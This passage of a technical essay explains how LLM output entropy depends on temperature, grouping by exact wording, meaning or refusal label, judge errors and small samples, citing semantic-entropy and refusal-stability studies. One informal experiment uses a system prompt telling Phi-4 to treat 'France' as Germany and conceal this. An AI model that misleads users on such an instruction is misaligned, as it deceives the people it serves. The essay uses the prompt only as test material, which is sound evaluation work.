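Suppose a model has one stock refusal with probability 0.2 and sixteen differently worded answers with probability 0.05 each. The refusal is the most likely text, but the model answers 80% of the time. Halving the temperature, if it applies to whole texts, squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The refusal's square is 0.04, and the sixteen answers' squares, at 0.0025 each, also add up to 0.04, so refusing and answering become equally likely. The entropy over texts falls from 3.92 to 3.00 bits, while the entropy over the two classes rises from 0.72 to 1.00 bits.

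| Temperature | Chance of refusal | Entropy over texts | Entropy over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 4.06 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20% | 3.92 | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 80% | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| 1/4 | 94% | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Merging categories reverses the direction in which entropy changes between temperatures of 2 and 1/2. The class entropy peaks where the model's usual behaviour switches from answering to refusing. A developer who tested only at low temperatures would find that the model nearly always refuses.

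This happens because the answers' probability is split among many wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, where "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they express the same concept. A low temperature favours the single most likely wording, even if a different meaning has a higher total probability across all its wordings.

Language models normally apply temperature to each token, which can give quite different results from applying it to whole texts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures are not equivalent and call the belief that they are a common misconception. In their example, a first token "a" leads to one text with weight 0.40, and "b" leads to two texts with weight 0.25 each. Squaring the weights of whole texts favours "a", at 0.160 to 0.125. Squaring the weights of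 the first tokens favours "b", at 0.250 to 0.160, because the weights of the two "b" texts are added before squaring. In a similar example, *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) finds that answers starting with a token whose continuations are uncertain have a probability of 0.213 when whole answers are sharpened and 0.308 when tokens are.

For the refusing model, the effect of halving the per-token temperature depends on where the texts diverge. Suppose the first token settles whether the model refuses and, if it doesn't, the second picks one of sixteen equally likely wordings. Halving the temperature then cuts the chance of refusal from 20% to 6%. The class entropy falls to 0.32 bits, but the text entropy rises from 3.92 to 4.09 bits because the model now almost always uses one of the sixteen wordings. If all seventeen texts instead start with different tokens and each first token has only one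 continuation, halving the per-token temperature has the same effect as halving the whole-text temperature, and the class entropy rises to 1 bit.

An analyst who works from token probabilities can miss all of this. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), common serving software typically reports probabilities for a temperature of 1, even when it sampled the tokens at another temperature. Entropy computed from those probabilities then describes a different distribution from the one that produced the text.

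An informal experiment on a home computer tested for the reversal in Phi-4, an open Microsoft model. The system prompt told the model that users who say "France" almost always mean Germany, and instructed it not to mention this and to open every reply with a random one-word interjection. The user then asked for the capital of France in exactly one word. The experimenter sorted the replies by which of a few strings, such as "Berlin", "Paris" or "Bonn", appeared first, and put the rest in an "other" class. They then measured the share of replies in the largest class, which they called "coalescence".

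The first run drew 100 replies at each temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. A second run doubled the number of temperatures and the number of replies at each. At temperature 0, the model's reply was Berlin. The share of Paris peaked at a temperature of around 0.25, where the share of Berlin dipped. Berlin's share then recovered to a broad peak near temperature 1. Berlin was the largest class throughout, so its share is the coalescence, and the model was less predictable at temperature 0.25 than at 1.

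This is evidence that the reversal can happen in a real model, but it comes from only one prompt, which the experimenter designed to cause odd behaviour. The experimenter also chose the strings informally. In the first run, a 10-token limit cut off some replies before they named a city, which produced a false bump in the "other" class. The bump shrank in the second run, which allowed longer replies. With 200 replies per temperature, the standard error of a share near one half is about 3.5 percentage points, so small dips in such a curve could easily be sampling noise.

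A larger study by Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, provides similar evidence. It didn't measure entropy, but the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Copies of a model talked to each other for 200 rounds without a set topic. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary of the Phi-4 conversations by about 36, while the average distance between separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. However, the models also write incoherent text at a temperature of 2, and passages of gibberish may resemble each other only because they have no meaning. The effect also wasn't steady across the temperatures in between.

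Lower temperatures usually make behaviour more predictable. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) found that responses agreed most in meaning at temperature 0, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal labels also agreed most at that temperature. Because there are exceptions, a developer can't infer from a drop in text entropy that behaviour has become more predictable too.

### Counting what each class contains

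Physicists have a measure that never falls when classes merge. A gas has far too many particles for anyone to track, so an observer measures something coarse, such as its total energy, and many detailed arrangements of the particles fit each result. *Observational entropy* counts the uncertainty about the result and also the uncertainty about the arrangement behind it. Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues (2020), in *A brief introduction to observational entropy*, give a version that works for any list of outcomes. In bits, it is

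S = p1 log2(V1/p1) + p2 log2(V2/p2) + … + pm log2(Vm/pm),

where p is the probability of a class and V is the number of detailed outcomes in it. This equals the Shannon entropy over the classes plus the average of log2 V.

Sorting the eight locked-car texts into "harmful" and "harmless" gives a Shannon entropy of 0.34 bits. The seven harmless texts have a total probability of 15/16, so the average log size is 15/16 × log2 7 = 2.63 bits, and the observational entropy is 2.97 bits. If every text has its own class, each V is 1, so the average log size is zero and the observational entropy falls to 2.75 bits.

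| Partition | Shannon entropy | Average log size | Observational entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Meaning | 1.875 | 0.875 | 2.75 |
| Refusal class | 1.06 | 1.75 | 2.81 |
| Harm | 0.34 | 2.63 | 2.97 |
| One class for everything | 0 | 3 | 3.00 |

The total rises because the formula treats all the outcomes in a class as equally likely. This replaces the last term of the chain rule, the true uncertainty within classes, with its largest possible value. Grouping by meaning adds nothing here because texts with the same meaning happen to be equally likely. Grouping by harm adds 0.22 bits because the harmless texts have probabilities from 1/16 to 1/4, but the formula treats them as equally likely. *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version* (2019) states the general theorem that refining a partition never increases observational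 entropy.

Observational entropy therefore measures how uncertain someone is about the exact text if they know only how likely each class is and how many texts it contains. Shannon entropy over harm measures uncertainty about the harm label. A developer who cares only about harm has little use for observational entropy, which is close to its maximum of 3 bits even though this model's harm label is the same 94% of the time.

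Šafránek and colleagues argue that neither term alone describes the system, and that only the sum of the two can count as its entropy. The Shannon entropy of a measurement with M possible results can't exceed log2 M whatever the system does, so they think it describes the measurement more than the system.

For text, though, even the sum depends on which detailed outcomes are listed. Adding one harmless text that the model never writes leaves the entropy over exact texts at 2.75 bits but raises the observational entropy over harm from 2.97 to 3.15 bits. If the list included every 20-token sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum could reach 312 bits, and nearly all of the sequences would be gibberish.

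Physicists meet a similar problem when a system can't reach many of the arrangements they could count. Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues (2025), in *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles*, describe a box of gas under gravity. Most conceivable arrangements fill the box evenly, but most of those with the right energy have the gas gathered near the bottom. Instead of counting all arrangements equally, they weight them by a prior, a probability distribution that reflects what the observer already knows about the system. An analyst could likewise weight texts by how often people write them, which would keep the gibberish from dominating the entropy. The entropy would then depend on that weighting as well as on the classes.

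## What changes when responses are grouped by meaning instead of exact wording?

Researchers often merge responses by meaning, because few users care whether a chatbot answers "Paris" or "It's Paris". In the locked-car example, this lowered the entropy from 2.75 to 1.875 bits, but that example included a table of what each text meant. For a real model, researchers need an *equivalence judge*, a model or rule that decides whether two responses belong in the same class. The judge's mistakes also change the entropy.

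### Entropy over exact wording

*String entropy* is the entropy when every distinct text is its own class. The chain rule lets us calculate it one token at a time. The uncertainty about a whole response is the uncertainty about its first token, plus the average uncertainty about the second token once the first is known, and so on until the response ends. The earlier model gives one stock refusal 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of sixteen equally likely answers. If the first token reveals only whether the model refuses, that token has 0.72 bits of entropy. The choice among sixteen answers has 4 bits but occurs in only 80% of responses, so the total is 0.72 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.92 bits.

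For longer responses, an analyst samples a set of them, adds up the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every step of each one, and averages the totals. The stop signal counts as a token, so the average includes uncertainty about where the response will end. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, call this average Canopy Entropy and prove that it equals the joint entropy of a response's length and content. Counting how often each text appears in repeated runs could not replace this method, because ten runs give at most log2 10, or 3.32, bits even if every text is different. The stories in their experiments had totals between about 640 and 1,900 bits.

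This calculation gives the entropy over token sequences, and one text can have several tokenisations. If the vocabulary contains "refund", "ref" and "und", a model can write "refund" as one token or two. Suppose it writes "refund" as one token with probability 0.45 and as two tokens with probability 0.05, and writes "deny" with probability 0.5. The entropy is 1.23 bits over token sequences but 1 bit over texts, because both tokenisations of "refund" produce the same text. Entropy over token sequences is therefore an upper limit on entropy over texts. Analysts who calculate the probability of a finished text usually count only its standard tokenisation, which here would give "refund" a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.5.

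Total entropy tends to grow with length, so researchers often divide it by the number of tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing a text's log-probability by its length means assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but it fails when the right answer is a word or two and a long response is a sign that the model is unsure. A per-token figure also depends on the model's vocabulary. A model that splits text into twice as many tokens as another has half as many bits per token for the same total entropy.

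### How fine-tuning changes the link between wording and meaning

Total and per-token entropy can move in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues compared three *base models*, which continue a text, with versions that their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each model received 100 prompts for each of four tasks (mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing) and produced 100 responses per prompt. Fine-tuning lowered the entropy per token in all twelve comparisons, which means the next token became easier to predict on average. It also lowered the total in ten of them, but for stories by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, the total rose by 29%, from about 1,000 bits to 1,290, so the whole story became harder to predict. Gemma's average per token dropped from 3.0 bits to 1.15, and these figures imply that its average story grew from roughly 330 tokens to 1,120.

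In base models, the longer responses to a prompt usually had less entropy per token, which suggests that they became repetitive. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on coding, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61.

Cheng and colleagues then asked whether responses with higher entropy in their wording also vary more in meaning. They measured variety in meaning as D, the average distance between the embeddings of responses to the same prompt, which lies between 0 and 1. Their regression controlled for task, length and model family. On a log-odds scale, the slope for entropy per token was 0.688 in base models and 2.011 in fine-tuned ones, so an increase of one standard deviation in entropy per token multiplied D/(1 − D) by about 2 in base models and about 7.5 in fine-tuned ones. At the same entropy and length, however, fine-tuned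 models had a lower baseline variety.

The contrast is probably less dramatic than it looks, because one standard deviation is a larger step for a fine-tuned model. Task averages ranged from 0.06 to 1.62 bits per token after fine-tuning, compared with 0.30 to 3.25 before. The regression also doesn't establish causation. Even so, it is good evidence that responses with the same string entropy can vary in meaning by very different amounts, so there is no fixed rate for converting one measure into the other.

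The wording of the prompt can shift string entropy too. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) describes a model assessing a patient that gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Another prompt with the same information changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of an urgent assessment stays at 0.60. If three other responses keep probabilities of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, string entropy rises from 1.98 to 2.04 bits, while the entropy over meanings stays at 1.49 bits.

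### Semantic entropy step by step

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy when texts with the same meaning share a class. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it with an algorithm that works without any list of possible meanings:

1. Sample several responses to the same prompt. Fewer than 20 are often enough for their purpose, which is to spot unreliable answers.
2. Take two responses and test whether each entails the other, which means that if one is true, the other must be true as well. A smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, does this. It reads the question along with both answers, because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim about anything.
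3. Put the two responses in the same class if the entailment holds in both directions. To save time, compare each new response with only one member of each existing class, and start a new class if none matches.
4. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each class.
5. Apply the entropy formula to the class totals.

If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, its string entropy is 1.36 bits and its semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. If the second answer were "Rome" instead, no two answers would share a meaning and both entropies would be 1.36 bits.

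The formula that Kuhn and colleagues printed for use on samples averages the surprise of the classes without weighting them by probability. In the example with two classes, it would give 1.74 bits instead of 0.47. Later versions weight each class by its share of the probability in the sample. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a discrete version that counts the responses in each class, for models whose providers do not reveal probabilities. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that weighting by probability and counting responses give the classes nearly the same shares on average.

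Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy picks out wrong answers, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a length-normalised entropy over token sequences, so most variation in wording does not help to identify wrong answers.

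Longer texts require another decision about categories. If a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. Those sentences differ in meaning, even if the model's only uncertainty is about which fact to mention first. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and calculated the entropy of new answers to those questions. This removes the uncertainty about which facts the biography will contain, so the measure is suited to checking facts but not to predicting the biography.

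### When the judge's verdicts do not form classes

A partition needs an *equivalence relation*, which has three properties. Every response matches itself. If A matches B, then B matches A. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, which is called transitivity. Mutual entailment in logic has all three properties, but a judge that decides each pair separately can easily break transitivity.

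Suppose three answers give the length of a bridge as 300, 310 and 320 metres, and the judge treats answers as equivalent if they differ by 10 metres but not if they differ by 20. The algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of each class. If 310 comes first, both of the others join its class and the entropy is zero. If 300 comes first, 310 joins its class but 320 does not, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. The order of the answers changes the entropy even though the answers and the judge's verdicts stay the same. Kuhn and colleagues assume transitivity, which lets them skip most of the comparisons.

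Comparing every pair of answers would still not determine the classes. An analyst could merge any answers connected by a chain of matches, which gives one class here, or require every pair within a class to match, which gives at least two. A rule that labels each response separately avoids this problem because it gives each response exactly one label. Dixon does this by mapping phrases to a list of states declared in advance, with a category for responses that fit none of them. This requires someone to know the possible meanings beforehand. The algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues forms classes from the sample itself, so two samples from the same prompt can produce different classes.

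### Judges that split too much or merge too much

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 responses by hand and found their judge 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Errors at this rate can have a large effect on the measured entropy. Suppose a judge with 92.7% accuracy sorts ten paraphrases of one answer, and its errors are independent and equally common for matching and non-matching pairs. The first paraphrase starts a class, and each of the other nine has a 92.7% chance of joining it, so all nine join only 51% of the time. If just one is left out, the entropy rises from zero to 0.47 bits.

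The entailment judge may be less accurate on questions with many right answers. McCabe and colleagues had a language model write such questions, giving it "Name a continent on Earth" as an example, and had a person sort another model's responses by meaning. On questions whose responses had several meanings, two versions of the judge agreed with the person on 84% and 85% of pairs of responses.

Some splits between answers are not clearly errors. A model in Farquhar and colleagues' study was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the judge put them in different classes. This made the model look uncertain, with 0.92 bits of entropy from these three answers alone. Farquhar and colleagues call the clustering overly sensitive here because the distinction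 probably didn't matter for that question. The distinction would matter, however, to someone filling in a form that asks for the day.

Hoche and colleagues argue that the judge is the main weakness of semantic uncertainty measures. They separate it from the *aggregator*, the formula that turns the judge's comparisons into a score, and note that researchers have mostly worked on new aggregators while borrowing judges from other tasks. They tested three borrowed judges, and a new one that they had trained, on pairs of answers whose relationship was already clear:

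| Borrowed judge | Pairs of answers | Mean similarity | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | Contradictory, nearly the same wording | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| The language model's internal states | Contradictory, same ending | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Entailment model | Equivalent, very different lengths | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Entailment model | Equivalent, full sentence and bare name | 0.27 | 0.57 |

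A judge that scores contradictory answers as similar will tend to merge them, making entropy too low, while one that scores equivalent answers as different will split them, making it too high. But the averages are not error rates, because a similarity of 0.91 for contradictions causes no errors if equivalent answers score 0.99 and the cut-off lies in between. The 0.29 also comes from deliberately hard cases, as Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest and longest of up to 20 correct answers to each question.

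Hoche and colleagues trained the new judge on answers from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B that another model had marked as right or wrong. Training raised the similarity between right answers to the same question and lowered it between right and wrong answers. The judge still groups wrong answers that mean the same thing. For example, it gave two ways of stating that the capital of France is Madrid a similarity of 0.98. They then put the judge into seven existing uncertainty measures, some of which use degrees of similarity instead of classes, and tried each on 18 combinations of model and dataset. The new judge improved performance in 120 of the 126 settings. The best measure with it had a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the best without it, and semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73.

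That 0.61 is well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy. The two studies used different models and questions, but answer length may also explain part of the gap. Farquhar and colleagues used answers of about a sentence, whereas Hoche and colleagues put no limit on length, and the entailment model handles differences in length badly.

These gains are strong evidence that the judge matters for spotting errors, but weaker evidence that the new classes capture meaning in general, because the training treats all right answers to a question as equivalent. That works for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Name a continent", which has several right answers with different meanings. The similarity cut-off matters nearly as much as the judge. For the discrete version of semantic entropy, the new judge raised the mean AUROC from 0.612 to 0.724 at a cut-off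 of 0.5. Moving the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the mean AUROC from 0.656 to 0.751, and it was still rising at the strictest value tested.

Tuning the cut-off separately for each model makes their entropies hard to compare. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) replace the entailment judge with clusters of embeddings and choose the settings that give the best AUROC for each model and dataset. The limit on how loose a cluster could be tended to be stricter for Falcon-7B-Instruct than for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Each model's entropy may be good at flagging that model's errors, but a difference between the two entropies could come entirely from the different standards for counting responses as the same.

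### Consistency and truth

Even perfect grouping by meaning would not make entropy a measure of correctness. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of clustering. The scores measure how consistent a model's answers are, so they cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

Chen and colleagues also found that the questions ranked as most uncertain vary with the method. They scored one set of science questions with one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the most uncertain questions under three methods. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.40, depending on the methods and the length of the lists. The lowest overlap was between the top 10% under semantic entropy and the top 10% under P(true), the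 probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. An overlap of 0.08 means that about 15% of each list appeared on the other, while two random lists would be expected to share 10%.

Disagreement with P(true) is not very surprising, since P(true) doesn't measure how much repeated answers vary. Semantic entropy and a score based on a graph of similarities are both meant to measure variety of meaning, so it is more surprising that they shared only about 24% of the questions in their top 10%. Ties could explain some of this, since semantic entropy has few possible values in a small sample, and any tied questions are ordered arbitrarily. The result comes from a single model and dataset, but it fits the evidence that the choice of judge and cut-off affects which answers count as different.

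Semantic entropy has a narrower purpose than the argument about truth assumes. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and stated that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Their AUROC of 0.79 shows that consistency is evidence of correctness but far from a guarantee.

In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty, the spread of a model's possible outputs, from confidence, the model's belief that its answer is right. Only confidence has a correct value to check against. In one of their examples, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, so its semantic uncertainty is low. The low figure is accurate as a guide to the model's behaviour, because the model will probably make the same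 mistake again. Chen and colleagues' objection applies when a developer treats that figure as a sign that the answer is true.

High entropy can also mislead, because a model's answers can differ in meaning and all be correct. McCabe and colleagues included the request to name a piece of classical music by Beethoven, who wrote hundreds. A model that chose among them at random would have high semantic entropy and never be wrong. The class probabilities also don't measure how likely a claim is to be true. In Dixon's example, calibration against known cases might turn a 0.60 probability of urgent language into a 0.51 probability that the patient's condition is urgent.

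### Meanings the sample has missed

Ten responses may not include every meaning a model can produce. Suppose it has five, with probabilities in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The rarest has a probability of about 0.09, and ten responses will miss it 40% of the time. An analyst who applies the entropy formula to the observed shares gets the plug-in estimate, which gives a missing meaning zero probability. This estimate is too low on average, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

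McCabe and colleagues use the number of meanings that appear only once to estimate how many have not appeared at all, as ecologists do when they count species. If ten responses fall into five classes of sizes 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, three of the ten have a meaning that no other response shares. The Good–Turing method therefore estimates a 3/10 chance that the next response will have a new meaning, so the classes seen so far cover about 70% of the probability. McCabe and colleagues also treat 70% as the share of all meanings already seen, which suggests a total of 5/0.7, or about seven.

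The Chao–Shen estimator uses the same clue to correct the entropy. In the example, it multiplies each observed share by 0.7 to leave room for unseen meanings. It then divides each class's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a class with that reduced share would appear at least once in ten responses. This gives extra weight to rare classes, to make up for those the sample missed. The correction raises the estimate from the plug-in value of 1.96 bits to 2.61 bits.

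The Good–Turing estimate of the number of meanings equals the observed count when no meaning appears exactly once, and it fails when every meaning does. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with a second estimate, based on how strongly the responses entail one another. They used the combined estimate to correct the entropy calculated from ten responses per question, then compared the result with a reference value calculated from 100. The corrected entropy had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On biomedical questions with Mistral-7B, its error was 64% lower than the plug-in estimate's. But it was at least ten times too high on three questions where Gemma-3-12B gave a very rare second meaning within the first ten responses.

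This test doesn't measure errors in judging meaning, because the same judge sorted the responses for both the estimate and the reference. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that puts paraphrases in separate groups can raise the final figure, while meanings missing from the sample lower it. An estimate could therefore look right because the two errors cancel.

The number of different meanings among a model's responses can be better than entropy for finding wrong answers. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, an estimate of this number was among the best methods, ahead of both standard versions of semantic entropy. The number of meanings corresponds to the Rényi entropy of order 0.

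Small samples also distort comparisons between wording and meaning. They usually miss more categories when responses are grouped by exact wording, so the plug-in estimate of entropy usually falls further below the true value. If ten responses all have different wording but the same meaning, the estimates are 3.32 bits for wording and zero for meaning. The true entropy of the wording could be hundreds of bits, in which case the 3.32-bit difference greatly understates how much of the uncertainty was about wording.

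### Rare meanings and weak judges

Sampling more responses improves estimates of semantic entropy even when the judge comparing their meanings is poor, but rare meanings slow the improvement. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, study a judge that declares two responses equivalent with probability q if their meanings differ and with a higher probability, q + Δ, if they match. They assume that the analyst knows both probabilities and that the verdicts are independent given the responses' meanings.

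An analyst can then learn about the distribution without sorting the responses by meaning. Suppose the judge labels 80% of matching pairs and 30% of non-matching pairs as equivalent, so q is 0.3 and Δ is 0.5. If it labels 55% of all pairs as equivalent, the share that really match is (0.55 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.5. Yu and Liu extend this idea by estimating the chance that three, four or more responses all share a meaning, then working out which class probabilities would produce those chances.

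Rare meanings are difficult because they hardly affect these chances but do affect entropy. A meaning with probability 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the chance that two responses match, but it contributes 0.066 bits to the entropy. For n responses and at most K meanings, Yu and Liu define

N = n^K × Δ^(2K − 2).

For a weak judge, the best possible estimator's worst-case squared error provably shrinks in proportion to 1/N if no meaning can be rare, but only in proportion to 1/N^(1/s) if s meanings can be rare, where s is at least 2. With five possible meanings and the same judge, halving the error takes roughly 1.3 times as many responses if none can be rare and 3 times as many if four can.

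"Weak" here strictly means that n × Δ² is close to zero. Judges for short factual answers are much better than that. With 92.7% accuracy on both kinds of pair, Δ is 0.85, so n × Δ² is already about 7 for ten responses. The result matters more for outputs whose meanings are hard to compare.

The assumption of independent verdicts is a more serious limit in practice. The entailment model that Hoche and colleagues tested tends to reject matches between short and long answers, so one long answer can fail to match every short one for the same reason. Sampling more responses averages out independent errors, but this error would still affect the entropy however many responses the analyst collected.

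## How predictable is a model when its responses are sorted by harm?

Safety evaluations rarely need to sort responses as finely as by meaning. Many use two or three labels, such as refusing, partly helping and complying, so the label of a model's response should be easier to predict than its exact text. Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety*, released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, has the data needed to measure how much easier.

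Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in most of the analysis) labelled each response "refuse", "partial" (limited help with caveats or warnings) or "comply". As in the locked-car example, these labels measure refusal, not harm.

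### A stability index and its entropy

Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's 20 responses that have the most common label. It is 1 when all the labels match, and with three labels it can't fall below 0.35, the value for a split of 7, 7 and 6. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. The *flip rate* is the share of requests whose responses don't all have the same label.

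The index is the share of responses in the largest class, so it determines the min-entropy but not the Shannon entropy. Labels split 10 and 10 have an index of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 11, 5 and 4 raises the index to 0.55 and the entropy to 1.44 bits. With three labels and a largest share s of at least 1/2, the entropy is at least 2(1 − s) bits, and it is highest when the other two labels are equally common. The average index across the four models was 0.946, so the average entropy per request was between 0.11 and 0.36 bits, out of a possible 1.58.

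Flip rates are harder to compare across studies because they rise with the number of runs. If a model has a 5% chance of giving a different label on each run, the chance of seeing a flip is 23% over five runs and 64% over 20, although the model's entropy is the same.

All of this assumes that the developer knows the request. Over the whole test set, 78.5% of Gemma's responses were refusals, 14.4% were partial and 7.1% complied, which gives an entropy of 0.95 bits. For a known request, Gemma's average index of 0.965 implies an average entropy of at most about 0.25 bits. Qwen 3 refused 92.5% of the time, so its entropy over the whole set was only 0.43 bits, but its average index was lower, at 0.938. Qwen 3 is therefore easier to predict when the request is unknown, while Gemma is easier, by the index, when it is known.

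### Where partial answers go

A benchmark with only two labels has to put partial answers under one of them. Larsen recalculated the results both ways:

| Partial answers count as | Flip rate | Average index | Unstable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate label | 24.9% | 0.946 | 10.2% |
| Compliance | 17.8% | 0.968 | 5.3% |
| Refusal | 11.4% | 0.976 | 4.8% |

The responses and the judge's original labels are the same in every row. Merging two labels cut the flip rate by more than half.

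The three flip rates also show which labels the requests moved between. A request that drew a mix of only refusals and partial answers stops flipping once partial answers count as refusals, so the drop from 24.9% to 11.4% means that 13.5% of requests drew that mix. By the same reasoning, 7.1% drew a mix of only partial answers and full compliance. The remaining 4.3%, about one request in 23, drew at least one outright refusal and at least one full compliance. Most flips were therefore smaller than the switch from refusing to helping fully that a reader might picture from the headline figure.

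Larsen gives the label counts for three unstable requests. Their entropies, in bits, are:

| Request | Refuse, partial, comply | Three labels | Partial as compliance | Partial as refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2, 11, 7 | 1.34 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Harmful instructions | 3, 9, 8 | 1.46 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Copyrighted passage | 10, 7, 3 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The copyrighted passage is the least predictable of the three if partial answers count as compliance and the most predictable if they count as refusals. This reversal is mathematically possible because neither two-label partition is finer than the other.

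### Texts and labels at temperature 0

Texts and labels are easiest to compare in the runs at temperature 0, where only rounding and similar effects should vary the output. Llama's five texts were identical, byte for byte, for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5's were for 17.6%. The labels flipped for only 5.1% of requests with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen 2.5.

Qwen 2.5's wording therefore varied for about three times as many requests as Llama's, but the label changed for only about 10% of those requests, compared with 19% for Llama. A developer who used text variation as a warning sign of unstable refusals would get far more false alarms from Qwen 2.5 than from Llama.

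*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At temperature 0, 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly from one run to the next, while the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

Across Larsen's four models, the average flip rate over five seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The increase was largest for Llama, from 5.1% to 23.6%, and Gemma reached only 12.6%.

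### What the judge adds

Some flips come from the judge. Among requests for which all five texts at temperature 0 were identical, Claude still gave mixed labels for 1 of Llama's 643 and 9 of Qwen 2.5's 154. In those ten cases, the sample has zero entropy over texts but positive entropy over labels. The rule that merging never raises entropy doesn't apply here, because it assumes a partition, in which each text belongs to exactly one class, and the judge labelled the same text differently on different occasions.

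At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from inconsistent labelling by the Claude judge, probably partly because Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests, it would produce mixed labels for about 42 of them even if the model's behaviour never changed in substance. The judge could then account for more than half of Qwen 2.5's flips. This extrapolation is rough, since texts that vary may be easier or harder to label than texts that don't.

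Different judges also disagree with each other. Larsen had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, and the two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 responses. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because both judges called most responses refusals. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

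Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random, at its own usual rates. The Llama judge labelled 87% of responses as refusals and Claude 80%, so by chance both would label the same response a refusal about 70% of the time. The other labels bring chance agreement to 71%. Kappa is therefore (0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712) = 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

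Claude gave the more compliant label in 81% of the disagreements, including 940 responses that it labelled "comply" and the Llama judge labelled "refuse". The reverse happened 6 times. This looks more like a difference in standards for what counts as help than random error. The judges agreed on only 46% of the 7,072 responses that remained after excluding those both labelled "refuse".

Merging labels affects raw agreement and kappa differently. Larsen's counts imply that the judges agree on 92.2% of responses if partial answers count as compliance and 94.2% if they count as refusals. Kappa rises to 0.72 in the first case but falls to 0.55 in the second. Merging can never lower raw agreement, but it also raises chance agreement, which kappa corrects for. A benchmark designer would therefore count partial answers as refusals if they relied on raw agreement, but as compliance if they relied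 on kappa.

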